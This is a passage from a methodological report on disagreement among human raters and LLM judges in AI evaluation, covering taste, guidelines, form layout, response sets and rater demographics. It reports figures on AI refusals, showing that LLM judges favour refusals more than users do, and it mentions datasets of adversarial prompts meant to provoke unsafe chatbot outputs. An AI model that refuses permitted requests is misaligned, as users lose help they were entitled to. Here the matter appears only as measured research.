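*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on taste, from creative writing. In the study, 60 people each read 100 pairs of short literary passages and chose one from each pair. The readers agreed with one another only minimally. But after training on 90 of one reader's choices, a small language model predicted that reader's other choices with 75.8% accuracy, and 15 choices were enough for about 70%. Predictions of the majority's choice were less accurate, at 67.7%, and an LLM with none of the study's data did about as well. Individual taste can therefore be consistent even when a group's ratings look random.

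The readers had also answered a survey about their reading habits and tastes, but their answers added little to the predictions. A team that wants to group raters by taste should therefore rely more on what raters choose than on what they say they like.

### LLM judges pick a winner anyway

Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would call a tie when people disagree over taste. They tested whether an LLM judge does this, using the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark. In MultiPref, the judge named a winner on 73.8% of the pairs where people disagreed, almost the same as the 73.1% where they agreed. In HelpSteer2, it named a winner on 57.3% of the pairs where people disagreed and 64.6% where they agreed. Someone who sees only that the judge named a winner can't tell whether people agreed on it.

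This matters for developers who have chosen a fixed policy for disputed cases, such as refusing whenever some people would consider an answer unsafe. The researchers looked at diverging MultiPref pairs in which one answer complied with a prompt from the Harmless dataset and the other refused. The judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both answers refused, the judge usually preferred one that encouraged the user to seek professional help over one that didn't, and it usually chose against one that simply said the model couldn't help.

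Answers that asked clarifying questions also scored lower. On a separate set of underspecified prompts, they averaged 6.94 out of 10, while answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48. The pattern was similar in WildBench, a benchmark of real users' prompts. Among the 50 prompts that the researchers' model ranked as most divisive, there were 21 where one model complied and the other refused, and the judge preferred the answer that complied every time. On six others, one model asked for clarification, and the judge preferred the other model's answer five times.

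LLM judges can be more lenient towards refusals than people are. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, analysed about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users enter a prompt and vote between two answers. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time when users voted, 31% when GPT-4o was the judge and 27% when Llama 3 70B was. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) had earlier found that refusals lowered people's overall scores for an answer more than any other type of error.

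These results are compatible. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied only pairs on which raters disagreed, whereas Pasch included refusals that hardly anyone liked. Ethical refusals still lost more often than they won with users and with both judges. Chatbot Arena users were also voting on responses to their own requests, so they had more reason to resent a refusal than a paid rater reading a response to someone else's request. Both judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, date from 2024, and newer ones may treat refusals differently.

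A judge can be too harsh on refusals by the standard of a divided panel but too lenient by the standard of the users who made the requests. Which standard is right depends on the purpose of the refusal. If the refusal protects someone other than the user, the user's annoyance is poor evidence that the model should have complied.

### Other tasks, other causes

Taste is much less prominent in research on offensive language. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) used tweets about covid-19, US presidential elections and Black Lives Matter. Five crowd workers had labelled each tweet offensive or not. A trained linguist assigned a cause to 2,574 tweets on which the workers had split three to two or four to one. For 1,699 of them, about two thirds, the main cause was "subjectivity", which covers raters' identity, beliefs and background. Ambiguity, such as sarcasm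 or metaphor, accounted for 20%, and missing information for 14%. Disagreement seemed to come from careless rating on only 12 tweets, probably because the dataset's creators had already screened out poor workers.

"Subjectivity" combines several of the six sources. Sandri and colleagues give a breakdown for part of their data, about 1,750 tweets, and put 729 of these under personal bias and 427 under swearing. People who disagree about whether "2nd wave about to be a bitch" is offensive may differ only in their tolerance for swearing, which is close to taste. People who disagree about a tweet calling Black Lives Matter a terrorist organisation are more likely to differ in their moral values or social position.

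The evidence for personal bias is weak, however. The researchers knew nothing about the individual raters, so they inferred bias when a tweet concerned a divisive topic. They suggest, for example, that raters who did not find attacks on Donald Trump offensive were probably Biden supporters. That may be true, but they did not ask the raters how they voted. Since the tweets came from three divisive topics, the researchers were bound to attribute many disagreements to personal bias.

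Raters' comments help show what they had in mind. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed 5,372 comments by people who had rated 1,000 AI-generated images for safety. The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a dataset of prompts designed to provoke unsafe images and the resulting pictures. The rating form covered bias, sexually explicit content and violence. It did not mention image quality, but raters often brought it up. One took a distorted face to be "indicative of pain", while another wrote of a different image that it was harmless and the man just had "a bit of a distorted face". Raters who disagree about such images may agree about violence and differ only over whether a technical fault counts as harm.

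Raters also gave two harm scores from 0 to 4, one for harm to themselves and one for harm to others. Men's scores averaged 0.77 for themselves and 1.13 for others, and women's averaged 0.98 and 1.21. If the only question on a form is "Is this harmful?", each rater has to decide whose harm to count, and two people with the same reaction can give different answers. The form did not define "others", so even with separate scores, raters could have had in mind children, the group in the picture or the general public.

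Some of the comments suggest moral disagreement. An LLM classifier found moral language in 24.4% of all comments. Comments about caring for others or about purity, a moral concern linked to disgust, were associated with higher harm scores and slightly lower agreement among raters. This is only a correlation, and the commenters were not typical of the raters. A third of the 637 raters wrote no comments, while 90 wrote more than 20 each, producing over a third of the total. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they also couldn't ask raters what their comments meant.

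### Guessed reasons and given reasons

In the studies of chatbot answers and tweets, coders looked at a disputed item and worked out why people might have disagreed. A plausible cause is easy to find this way, since a coder can always name verbosity when one answer is long and the other short. Zhang, Wang and colleagues coded only diverging pairs, so their figures don't show whether answers differed in length less often when raters agreed. If they differed just as often, length would be a poor explanation of the disagreements.

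Their list also has no category for rater mistakes, because "errors" refers to mistakes in the chatbot's answers. They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not rater error. This is plausible given how predictable individual choices were in *LiteraryTaste*, but they could hardly have reached the opposite conclusion with this list.

Coders can agree on the cause of a disagreement and still be wrong, because they may make the same wrong guess. Sandri and colleagues' two linguists reached a kappa of 0.591 on a sample of 200 tweets. About 40% of the 2,574 tweets had more than one cause, but the published shares count only the first cause. Subjectivity was paired most often with missing information, and the two can be hard to separate. Xu and Jurgens point out that people with different identities may resolve the same ambiguity in systematically different ways. More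 context might therefore settle some of the disagreements that the linguist attributed to subjectivity.

A better method is to ask the raters to classify their own disagreements. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had three people answer detailed questions about what Reddit comments implied, such as whom a comment targeted and whether it criticised their nature or their behaviour. For 47 English comments, the raters then looked at one another's answers, corrected their own errors and classified the remaining disagreements.

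Some of the raters' answers differed but were compatible. One commenter wondered whether an earthquake was God's punishment for the Turkish president's religious politics. One rater had recorded harm to Muslim Turks, while the others had recorded bad behaviour by the president or his government. The raters agreed that all these answers were correct. In other cases they really disagreed, though they usually accepted the other interpretation as valid. For example, they differed over whether a comment about "the GOP" was aimed at the whole Republican Party or at Donald Trump's far-right supporters.

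Before the sorting, all three raters gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After corrections, and with compatible answers counted as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. On what kind of claim a comment made, kappa had been only 0.06, which looks close to guessing, but the raters could reconcile their answers on 72% of comments. Agreement was lower when all the answers about a comment had to fit together, rising from 4% to 43%.

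The sample was small, and Schouten and colleagues included only comments whose implied meaning all three raters considered toxic. That left out disputes about whether a comment was toxic at all, where moral conflict would be most likely to appear. The raters also settled some of the categories by discussion, and may have been generous to colleagues whose answers they could see.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) reduces this social pressure by keeping the answers anonymous. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, and explained their labels. Each person then judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations made sense, including their own, without having to agree on a final answer. If a rater rejects her own earlier explanation, she probably made a mistake. If she and others accept explanations for two different labels, both labels are defensible.

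Raters' explanations have limits too, because people may justify a choice after making it. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorted explanations from the same kind of task and found that individuals differed in the labels they favoured and the kind of reasoning they tended to give. Still, unlike a coder's guess, an explanation gives the team something to check with the rater.

### What to do with a split over taste

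Suppose two chatbots differ only in the length of their answers, and 60% of users prefer the longer ones. If a large panel votes on every prompt, the majority will choose the longer answer almost every time. The benchmark score will then be close to 100–0, although 40% of users prefer the other chatbot.

One solution is to report results by type of user, so that people can see which chatbot suits them. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) suggests a possible grouping for AI-written stories, tracing conflicting ratings to readers who care more about surface features and readers who care more about the story as a whole. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) found no single shared preference on subjective prompts and proposes rankings that adapt to the user. Both approaches need several individual ratings from each person. They suit differences in taste, but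 not disputes like the care-home case, where the answer also affects someone else.

Another solution is to control for style, either by giving raters answers of similar length and layout or by adjusting the results statistically. In Pasch's data, an answer one standard deviation longer than average was about 11 percentage points more likely to win when users judged, 6 points when GPT-4o judged and 13.5 points when Llama 3 70B judged. But a statistical adjustment usually removes only the average effect. If half of users prefer longer answers and half prefer shorter ones, the average effect is zero and the adjustment does nothing, even if every user votes on length alone. Adjusting for length can also remove useful information, since a longer answer may contain a fact that the shorter one lacks.

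As a third solution, Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend that general tests of what models can do leave out items on which people disagree. This makes sense when style is irrelevant to the ability being tested, but not for a benchmark like the one in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), whose 1,800 pairs of texts are meant to test stylistic preference.

Dropping items also requires a reliable way to find them. The researchers' best model ranked a pair that sharply divided raters above one they agreed on about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model also doesn't identify why raters split. Of the 50 WildBench prompts it ranked as most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, which is often a dispute about safety. A team that removed all 50 could discard moral conflicts along with differences in taste. The team should check the cause of a disagreement before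 dropping an item, and publish how many items it dropped and why.

For a benchmark of harm, the simplest solution is to ask about taste separately. Wang and colleagues suggest doing this for images by asking one question about distortion and another about its effect on harm. The team evaluating the care-home reply could likewise ask whether raters like the chatbot's soothing tone before asking whether the advice is harmful. Raters who find the tone cloying could then say so, and the team could check whether they still rate the advice as more harmful than others do.

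## Experiments that change the wording, the answer options or the discussion

The linguist in Sandri and colleagues' study could only guess why five people had disagreed about a tweet. An experimenter can keep the items the same, change one feature of the task, such as the wording of the question or the answer options, and see whether the disagreement goes away. If raters agree more when the question is clearer, the old wording caused at least part of their disagreement.

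Experimenters usually give each version of a task to a different group, because people who had already answered one version might remember it. They assign raters to groups at random, so that each group has roughly the same mix of ages, politics and temperaments. A large gap between the groups' answers then probably comes from the difference between the versions. But because no rater answers both versions, the experimenter can see that a new wording shifted the answers, but not whether it changed anyone's opinion.

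### Asking the same people twice

To tell whether a new wording changed raters' answers, a team needs to know how much answers vary when the same question is repeated. Xu and Jurgens took their figure of 25% inconsistent answers from *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), in which crowd workers answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. The workers labelled 50 items from each of four datasets. Two tasks were social, asking whether a text was offensive and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective. The other two were linguistic, asking whether one sentence follows from another (entailment) and whether an expression refers to something (anaphora). Thirty people began the first task, and 16 completed both rounds of all four.

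| Task | Same rater, two weeks apart | Two different raters |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Entailment | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Anaphora | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four | 74.2% | 66.7% |

A few careless people did not cause this. The least consistent rater repeated 67.5% of their answers and the most consistent 81.5%.

These figures give a rough upper limit on how much of the disagreement could be noise. Across the four tasks, two different raters disagreed 33.3% of the time, and a single rater disagreed with their own earlier answer 25.8% of the time. If all 16 raters had held the same views and the same doubts about every item, they would have disagreed with one another about as often as with themselves. So raters' own inconsistency could account for about three quarters of the disagreement between them. Lasting differences between people account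 for the other 7.5 percentage points. For offensive language alone, the upper limit is about 80%.

The ceiling applies to these items and may be much lower for others. Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately picked items on which earlier raters had disagreed, and raters probably change their answers less often on a plain insult or a harmless remark. Two earlier studies found that raters became less consistent as the time between rounds grew, so a team that repeats items within one session will partly measure how well raters remember their first answers.

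The true share of noise could also be far below the ceiling, because raters can change their answers without making a mistake. Suppose half the raters have a firm view on an item, while the other half find both answers reasonable and choose at random each time. The first half always repeat their answers and the second half do so half the time. Self-agreement would then be 75% without any mistakes, which is almost exactly what the study found.

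Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to separate ambiguity from real differences of view by measuring both whether raters agree with each other and whether they agree with their own earlier answers. If raters disagree with each other but stick to their own answers, they probably have different perspectives. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the raters were careless. To test this, two postdoctoral researchers labelled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels had no significant relation to either kind of agreement. Abercrombie and colleagues had also expected raters to be more self-consistent on the social tasks than on the linguistic ones, but they weren't.

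The idea may still be right, because the labels were a poor test of it. The two postdocs agreed little, with a kappa of 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offensive language, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora. But for now, no one can use these two numbers to tell why raters disagree.

Repeat ratings have a more modest use in checking whether an answer was a mistake. A rater who objects to deceiving the father today and again in two weeks probably didn't click the wrong button, so the team has a reason to keep that rater, however often they dissent. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how consistent individual annotators were. Over half of those papers were on machine translation.

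LLM judges also need to be checked for consistency. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that judges gave inconsistent scores when they rated the same material more than once, and that in the worst case the scores were almost arbitrary. A team that runs its judge only once can't tell whether a second run would give the same score.

### Detailed rules or personal opinion

Rewriting the instructions can change agreement far more than changing the statistic used to measure it. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

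| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two raters. The group with detailed guidelines agreed far more than the other two groups, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

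The group given the short definition provides the best evidence on whether ambiguity caused the disagreement. If people had disagreed mainly because they lacked a common definition, giving them one should have reduced disagreement, but it did not. This group also tended to disagree about the same posts as the people who gave their personal opinion. Röttger and colleagues conclude that raters with little guidance fall back on their own views even when the question asks about "criteria". Ambiguity could still have contributed, because a short definition can leave most borderline posts undecided. Long guidelines reduce disagreement by deciding more of those cases in advance.

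The experiment can't settle whether the detailed guidelines resolved the raters' disagreement or just imposed one side of it, because nobody asked the second group what they personally thought. A kappa of 0.78 shows that people can apply the guidelines in much the same way, but it isn't evidence that they accept them. A rater can agree that a post meets the criteria while thinking the criteria are wrong, just as a tax inspector can calculate what someone owes while thinking the tax is unjust.

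It would have helped to ask the second group, after they had labelled the posts by the rules, whether they personally felt each one was hateful. If their personal answers had varied as much as the first group's, the rules would have imposed a view. If those answers had also converged, the rules would have either cleared up a confusion or persuaded people, and the raters' reasons might have shown which. The team with the care-home reply could do the same by asking raters to apply the guideline "count deception as harm" and then asking whether they agree with it.

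Imposing a rule is sometimes right. A social media company can't moderate posts by each moderator's own opinion, and in 2021 a whistleblower shared 300 pages of guidelines that Facebook's moderators used. Röttger and colleagues call the use of such guidelines prescriptive, because they prescribe one belief for everyone to apply. They call surveying raters' own beliefs descriptive, and they don't think either approach is better in general. Written rules have the advantage that outsiders can read them and object, although the people a rule affects most may have had no part in writing it.

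How to interpret a kappa of 0.20 depends on what raters were asked to do. If they were asked to apply a rule, disagreement means that somebody misapplied it or that it has a gap, and the team should fix whichever it is. If they were asked for their own views, the low agreement may accurately reflect a divided public.

Failing to choose between applying a policy and surveying opinions is the worst option. The third group's question sounded official, but its answers closely resembled personal opinions. A benchmark that asks "Does this reply encourage harm?" and adds a two-line definition is likely to have the same problem. Its labels do not follow a consistent policy, and three or five raters per item are too few for a good survey of opinion.

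Even detailed rules leave some judgement to the rater. The second group still disagreed about 6% of the time, and Röttger and colleagues point out that legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. They also cite an earlier experiment in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but did not eliminate it.

LLM judges may respond to new rules less than people do. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) describes a test in which Alloula and colleagues gave judges modified definitions of safety. Applying the new definitions faithfully would have changed more than 15% of the judges' predictions, but the judges changed only 5% on average. Their responsiveness more than doubled when the same rubric was presented as a neutral classification task, so failure to understand the task does not fully explain the result. A team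 that rewrites its definition of harm and reruns its judge could therefore get scores that mostly reflect the judge's old idea of safety. It should first check the judge on items where the old and new definitions give different answers.

### The same definitions on a different screen

Changing the layout of a labeling task can also change the labels, even when the criterion stays the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. Everyone read the same tutorial, with definitions and examples, and could look up the definitions at any time. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts and collected three ratings per tweet for each layout.

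| Layout | Ratings "offensive" | Ratings "hate speech" |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

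The share of tweets labelled as hate speech was a quarter higher in the fourth layout than in the first, although the tweets and definitions were identical. Raters who went through their whole batch twice called more tweets offensive if they did the offensive-language round first. In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, which Kern and colleagues set out to extend, raters labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

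Several mechanisms could explain these results. Survey researchers have long known that respondents often save effort by settling for an answer that is good enough. With both questions on one screen, someone who has ticked "offensive" may feel finished with the tweet and not consider hate speech. People who go through 50 tweets a second time may be tired. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as one possible explanation for some of their results, but they did not test the mechanisms separately.

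These differences matter most to anyone who reads absolute scores. If a benchmark's raters label 27% of a model's replies harmful, and 33% a year later on a redesigned form, the model may not have changed. Kern and colleagues suspect that the one-screen layout is the most common in practice, since it needs the fewest clicks. That layout also produced the fewest labels of both kinds.

The effect on individual tweets is harder to judge. Kern and colleagues took the majority label for each tweet under each layout and compared the layouts in pairs. For hate speech, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.48 to 0.60. But each majority came from just three people, and different people worked on each layout. Two groups using the same layout would also have disagreed on many tweets, and the study didn't measure how often. The overall shares are firmer evidence, because each comes from about 9,000 ratings.

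The researchers also trained language models on the labels from each layout. Models trained on the one-screen labels were slightly worse at detecting offensive language, with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) of 0.77, compared with 0.79 to 0.80 for the others. Models did no better on labels from the layout they were trained on than on labels from the other layouts. Layout had a smaller and less regular effect on the models than on how often people chose a label.

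Because the researchers assigned layouts at random, differences in values or expertise are unlikely to explain the gaps between the groups. More plausibly, many people have no fixed boundary for "hate speech" and settle on one as they work, partly in response to the form. The definitions were loose enough to allow this. In this report's terms, the layout affected how raters resolved an ambiguity rather than changing their opinions about hate speech.

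Kern and colleagues offer two interpretations of such effects. If every tweet has one true label, at least some layouts introduce error. If the labels from all five layouts are equally valid, the layouts measure slightly different concepts, and whoever designs the form chooses between them. In either case, the team needs to publish the form as well as the definitions, and should keep the form unchanged when comparing models or years. Survey research suggests this is especially important for value-laden questions, because wording and order affect answers about opinions more than answers about facts.

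### Letting raters accept more than one answer

Guerdan and colleagues compare forced choice with response sets, in which raters tick every answer they consider reasonable.

Suppose 100 people rate a comment for toxicity. Twenty accept only "toxic", 30 accept only "not toxic", and 50 think either answer is reasonable. If 20% of those 50 pick "toxic" on a forced-choice form, the comment scores 30% toxic. If 80% do, it scores 60%, and the gold label changes to "toxic" although nobody has changed their view.

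In the researchers' formula, O = F(Eθ\*), the raters' considered views θ\* are here 0.2 for "toxic" only, 0.3 for "not toxic" only and 0.5 for both. E covers slips, F covers how raters choose between answers they accept, and O is the result the team sees. If nobody slips, and f is the probability that someone who accepts both answers picks "toxic", the share of "toxic" ratings is

O(toxic) = 0.2 + 0.5f

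which passes one half when f passes 0.6. Slips come in before the choice. Say that one in ten of the undecided raters overlooks the case for "not toxic" and so accepts only "toxic". The shares after error are then 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, and with f at 0.2 the comment scores 34% toxic instead of 30%.

More raters would make the estimate of O more precise but would not show which combination of views, slips and habits of choice produced it. Response sets give the team more information. In the example without slips, 70% of raters would accept "toxic" and 80% would accept "not toxic". Neither figure depends on f, and they add up to 150% because half the raters would accept both answers.

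The team still has to decide how to use these figures. It might suppress any comment that at least half of raters would accept calling toxic, including this one, or only comments that hardly any rater would accept calling "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues treat this cut-off as a policy decision, which response sets can inform.

Forced choice can also lead a team to pick the wrong LLM judge. Suppose f is 0.2, so the human majority is "not toxic". One judge, over repeated runs, has exactly the same spread of response sets as the raters, but picks "toxic" 80% of the time when it accepts both answers. Its most frequent answer is therefore "toxic", which is scored as wrong. A second judge accepts only "not toxic" on every run, so it is scored as right.

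Guerdan and colleagues recommend instead comparing how often the judge and the raters accept each answer, and adding up the squared differences. The first judge's error is then 0. The second judge accepts "toxic" 0% of the time, compared with 70% for the raters, and "not toxic" 100% of the time, compared with 80%, so its error is 0.7² + 0.2², or 0.53. The standard test ranks the second judge higher on this comment, even though half the raters accept both answers and that judge never does.

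The 31% loss from standard validation in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* was a worst case across real rating tasks, and it depends on an assumption about human raters. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had no human response sets to compare with the judges'. According to the August 2025 preprint, they modelled these sets by assuming that some proportion of raters who had picked the negative answer, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of values for that proportion. For the LLM judges, they could measure it directly by asking each question in both forced-choice and response-set formats, ten times per item.

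The judges resolved their doubts very differently. When they rated the fluency of summaries and picked the negative answer, the proportion of cases in which they would have accepted the positive one ranged from 0.10 for one judge to 0.53 for another. People are unlikely to match whichever judge a team is testing.

On one task about whether one sentence follows from another, standard validation picked the same judge as a direct test of the judges' estimates did. On the fluency task, one agreement measure favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points of error to that estimate. Newer judges may behave differently from these old models, but the problem comes from the rating form, so a better model would not remove it.

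The formula assumes that slips and habits of choice are the same for all raters of an item, which is a weakness for value-laden ratings. When in doubt about the care-home reply, older raters might choose "harmful" because they picture themselves as the father, while carers might choose "fine". Then f would depend on stakeholder position, and a correction estimated from one group would be wrong for the other. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that real raters may not fit the assumption.

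Response sets also don't fully explain why raters are divided. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes instructions that lack context, such as what a speaker intended, from those that rely on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". Both count as ambiguity here, but the first needs more information and the second needs a better definition. A rater who ticks both boxes may have either problem, or may understand the item fully and be morally torn. Two raters who read "harm" differently, each without noticing the other reading, will tick one box each and seem to disagree firmly. It would help to follow up by asking, "What would you need to know to choose one answer?" A rater who wants to know how advanced the father's dementia is has found a gap in the item, while one who says "nothing" may have a moral doubt that more detail won't remove.

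Ticking several answers takes more thought than choosing one, so Guerdan and colleagues suggest ways to limit the extra effort. The simplest is to offer the "maybe" option, or "tie" when raters compare two outputs. A team that already has a large forced-choice dataset can collect both forced-choice and multiple-answer ratings for a small part of it, then use the relationship between them to adjust the rest. In their experiments, 100 such pairs of ratings worked almost as well as complete information. If a team can't collect these pairs, they recommend comparing the judge with the spread of human answers rather than the majority label.

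A middle option only helps if the judge uses it. In a small pilot, Reynolds labeled 11 of 54 model outputs as partial successes. Reynolds tested three judge models, each with two amounts of information, and no combination identified more than two of the 11. The combination with the best overall agreement never used the partial-success label. Full successes were much more common, so a judge could score well without using the middle option.

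### When raters talk it over

Discussion changes several things at once. Raters may notice their own mistakes, learn a fact, discover that they understood the question differently from one another, hear a moral argument they had not considered, or find out that they are outnumbered.

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers discuss disputed answers in two text classification tasks, one fairly objective and one subjective. Whether the workers resolved a dispute depended on how divided they were at the start and why, and on how much and how well they discussed it. Discussion could also make answers more accurate. Social pressure alone would not easily explain that, because it pulls people towards the majority whether or not the majority is right. But researchers can use accuracy to test this only where they have a trustworthy answer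 to compare with. They have none for the care-home reply, so agreement there could come from good arguments or from a wish to finish.

The three raters in *ToxiREX* reviewed one another's answers. They corrected mistakes and resolved apparent conflicts, but some differences of interpretation remained. If the team had required a single answer for each comment, at least one rater would have had to accept an answer they disagreed with, and the dataset would have shown more agreement than there was.

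Labels reached by consensus can also be uninformative. In a study by Abercrombie and colleagues, two postdocs settled their differences by discussion with a third researcher, but the labels they agreed on did not help to explain how raters had behaved.

Some disagreements disappear without discussion when people answer again. In Abercrombie and colleagues' study, raters changed 25.6% of their answers about offensive language after two weeks. If two raters disagree on a yes/no question and each independently has a 25.6% chance of changing their answer, the chance that exactly one changes, so that they now agree, is 2 × 0.256 × 0.744, or 38%. A study that selects disputed items, lets raters discuss them and reports that 38% of the disagreements ended may therefore have found no effect of discussion. It needs a comparison group that rates the same items again without discussion. It should also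 include items on which raters first agreed, since some of those raters will disagree the second time.

To separate persuasion from pressure, the experimenter could add two more groups. One would see the other raters' votes but not their reasons, and the second would read the reasons but not see the vote counts. If votes alone change people's answers as much as a full discussion does, the arguments probably have little effect. That would not prove that raters felt pressured, because someone unsure of a fact may sensibly treat five opposing votes as evidence. Everyone should give a final answer in private, ideally some weeks later, so that they don't feel they have to please a colleague. *VariErr NLI* took a related precaution by keeping explanations anonymous.

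Adding context can help more than discussion when raters disagree because an item is unclear. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) measured ambiguity and disagreement separately in a first round of ratings, then added context where the item was unclear and used discussion where raters held different views. This reduced uncertainty on the most uncertain items in tests on ratings of word similarity and toxic comments. It also costs less than discussing every item, and raters don't have to debate a comment when they only need to see the sentence before it.

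For the care-home reply, the team could first tell raters how advanced the father's dementia is and what happened when his daughter told him the truth. Raters who still disagree could then exchange reasons anonymously and rate the reply again in private. Some may find that they disagreed only about whether "harm" includes distress. If others still disagree about whether a promise to a confused man binds his daughter, the team should keep both answers in the data.

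## Statistical studies of large rater pools

Researchers can randomly assign raters to a form or a set of guidelines, but not to an age or an ethnic group, so they study stakeholder position by recruiting many people from different groups and comparing their ratings.

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They removed raters who seemed careless, which left 104. Each rater answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" counted as judging it unsafe.

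*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which the user writes "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black raters more sensitive to the subject. Their explanation is plausible, but with such small groups, a gap this wide would appear by chance in roughly one in 50 conversations, and the dataset has 350. To find out whether groups differ in general, researchers need to analyse all the ratings together and separate differences between groups from differences between individuals.

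### Splitting a rating into parts

A multilevel model does this by treating each rating as a sum:

rating = overall mean + item effect + rater effect + group effect + group-by-item interaction + residual

Suppose a woman of 74 scores the care-home reply 3 for harm on a scale from 0 to 4. With invented numbers, her score might break down like this:

| Part | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
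| Overall mean | The average of all ratings of all items | 1.0 |
| Item effect | How much more harmful people in general find this reply than the average item | +0.8 |
| Rater effect | How much stricter she is, across all items, than others in her group | +0.5 |
| Group effect | How much stricter people over seventy are, across all items, than raters in general | +0.2 |
| Group-by-item interaction | How much more people over seventy object to this reply than their usual strictness would predict | +0.6 |
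| Residual | Whatever is left over | −0.1 |

Everyone who rates the reply shares the overall mean and the item effect, so disagreement about it comes from the other four parts. None of these corresponds to a single cause. A rater may be strict because they read "harm" broadly or because they hold strict moral views. Stakeholder position should appear in the group effect and the interaction, but so would expertise if older raters knew more about dementia. The interaction is usually better evidence of position, because a group that objects specifically to deceiving old people probably has a stake in the issue, whereas a group that gives higher scores to everything may only be using the scale differently.

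The residual also combines two sources of variation. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) distinguish situational noise, such as tiredness, from the way a particular person responds to a particular item. The model can't separate the two if each person rates each item only once. Whether a rater's consistent strictness is an error or a legitimate view depends on whether each item has one true label. Chew and colleagues offer a test of this, but they demonstrate it on sentence inference, where values matter much less than in judgements of harm.

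The model is called multilevel because it treats raters and items as samples from larger populations. It estimates how much individuals typically differ and compares the gap between groups with that spread. If people within each group vary widely, a gap between the averages of two small groups is weak evidence that the groups differ.

Homan and colleagues fitted such models to the DICES conversations and a companion set, with 252 raters and about 101,000 ratings in total. A model with only rater and conversation effects accounted for 59% of the variation. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60%. The rater effects in the simpler model had already absorbed any differences between groups, so the small gain doesn't show that the groups are alike.

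Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations of the two did. For instance, South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call a conversation safe, while East Asian women were less likely to call one unsafe. Age had a clear effect, although the paper is inconsistent about its direction.

Other findings rest on very few people. The dataset has ten Indigenous raters, and the model estimated that those with no education beyond high school were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content. The 95% interval ran from 0.79, a slightly lower likelihood, to 15.71, a likelihood nearly 16 times as high. One or two unusual raters could produce this result.

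### DIVE: small gaps between groups, wide disagreement within them

The comments about AI-generated images that Wang, Díaz and colleagues analysed come from the DIVE dataset, which Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) present in *Whose View of Safety?* They designed its rater pool to make group comparisons more reliable, recruiting 23 to 25 people for each of the 30 combinations of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups. After quality checks, 637 people remained. Each rated about 50 of the 1,000 prompt-image pairs, so each pair received about 32 ratings. Agreement was low, with a reliability of 0.24.

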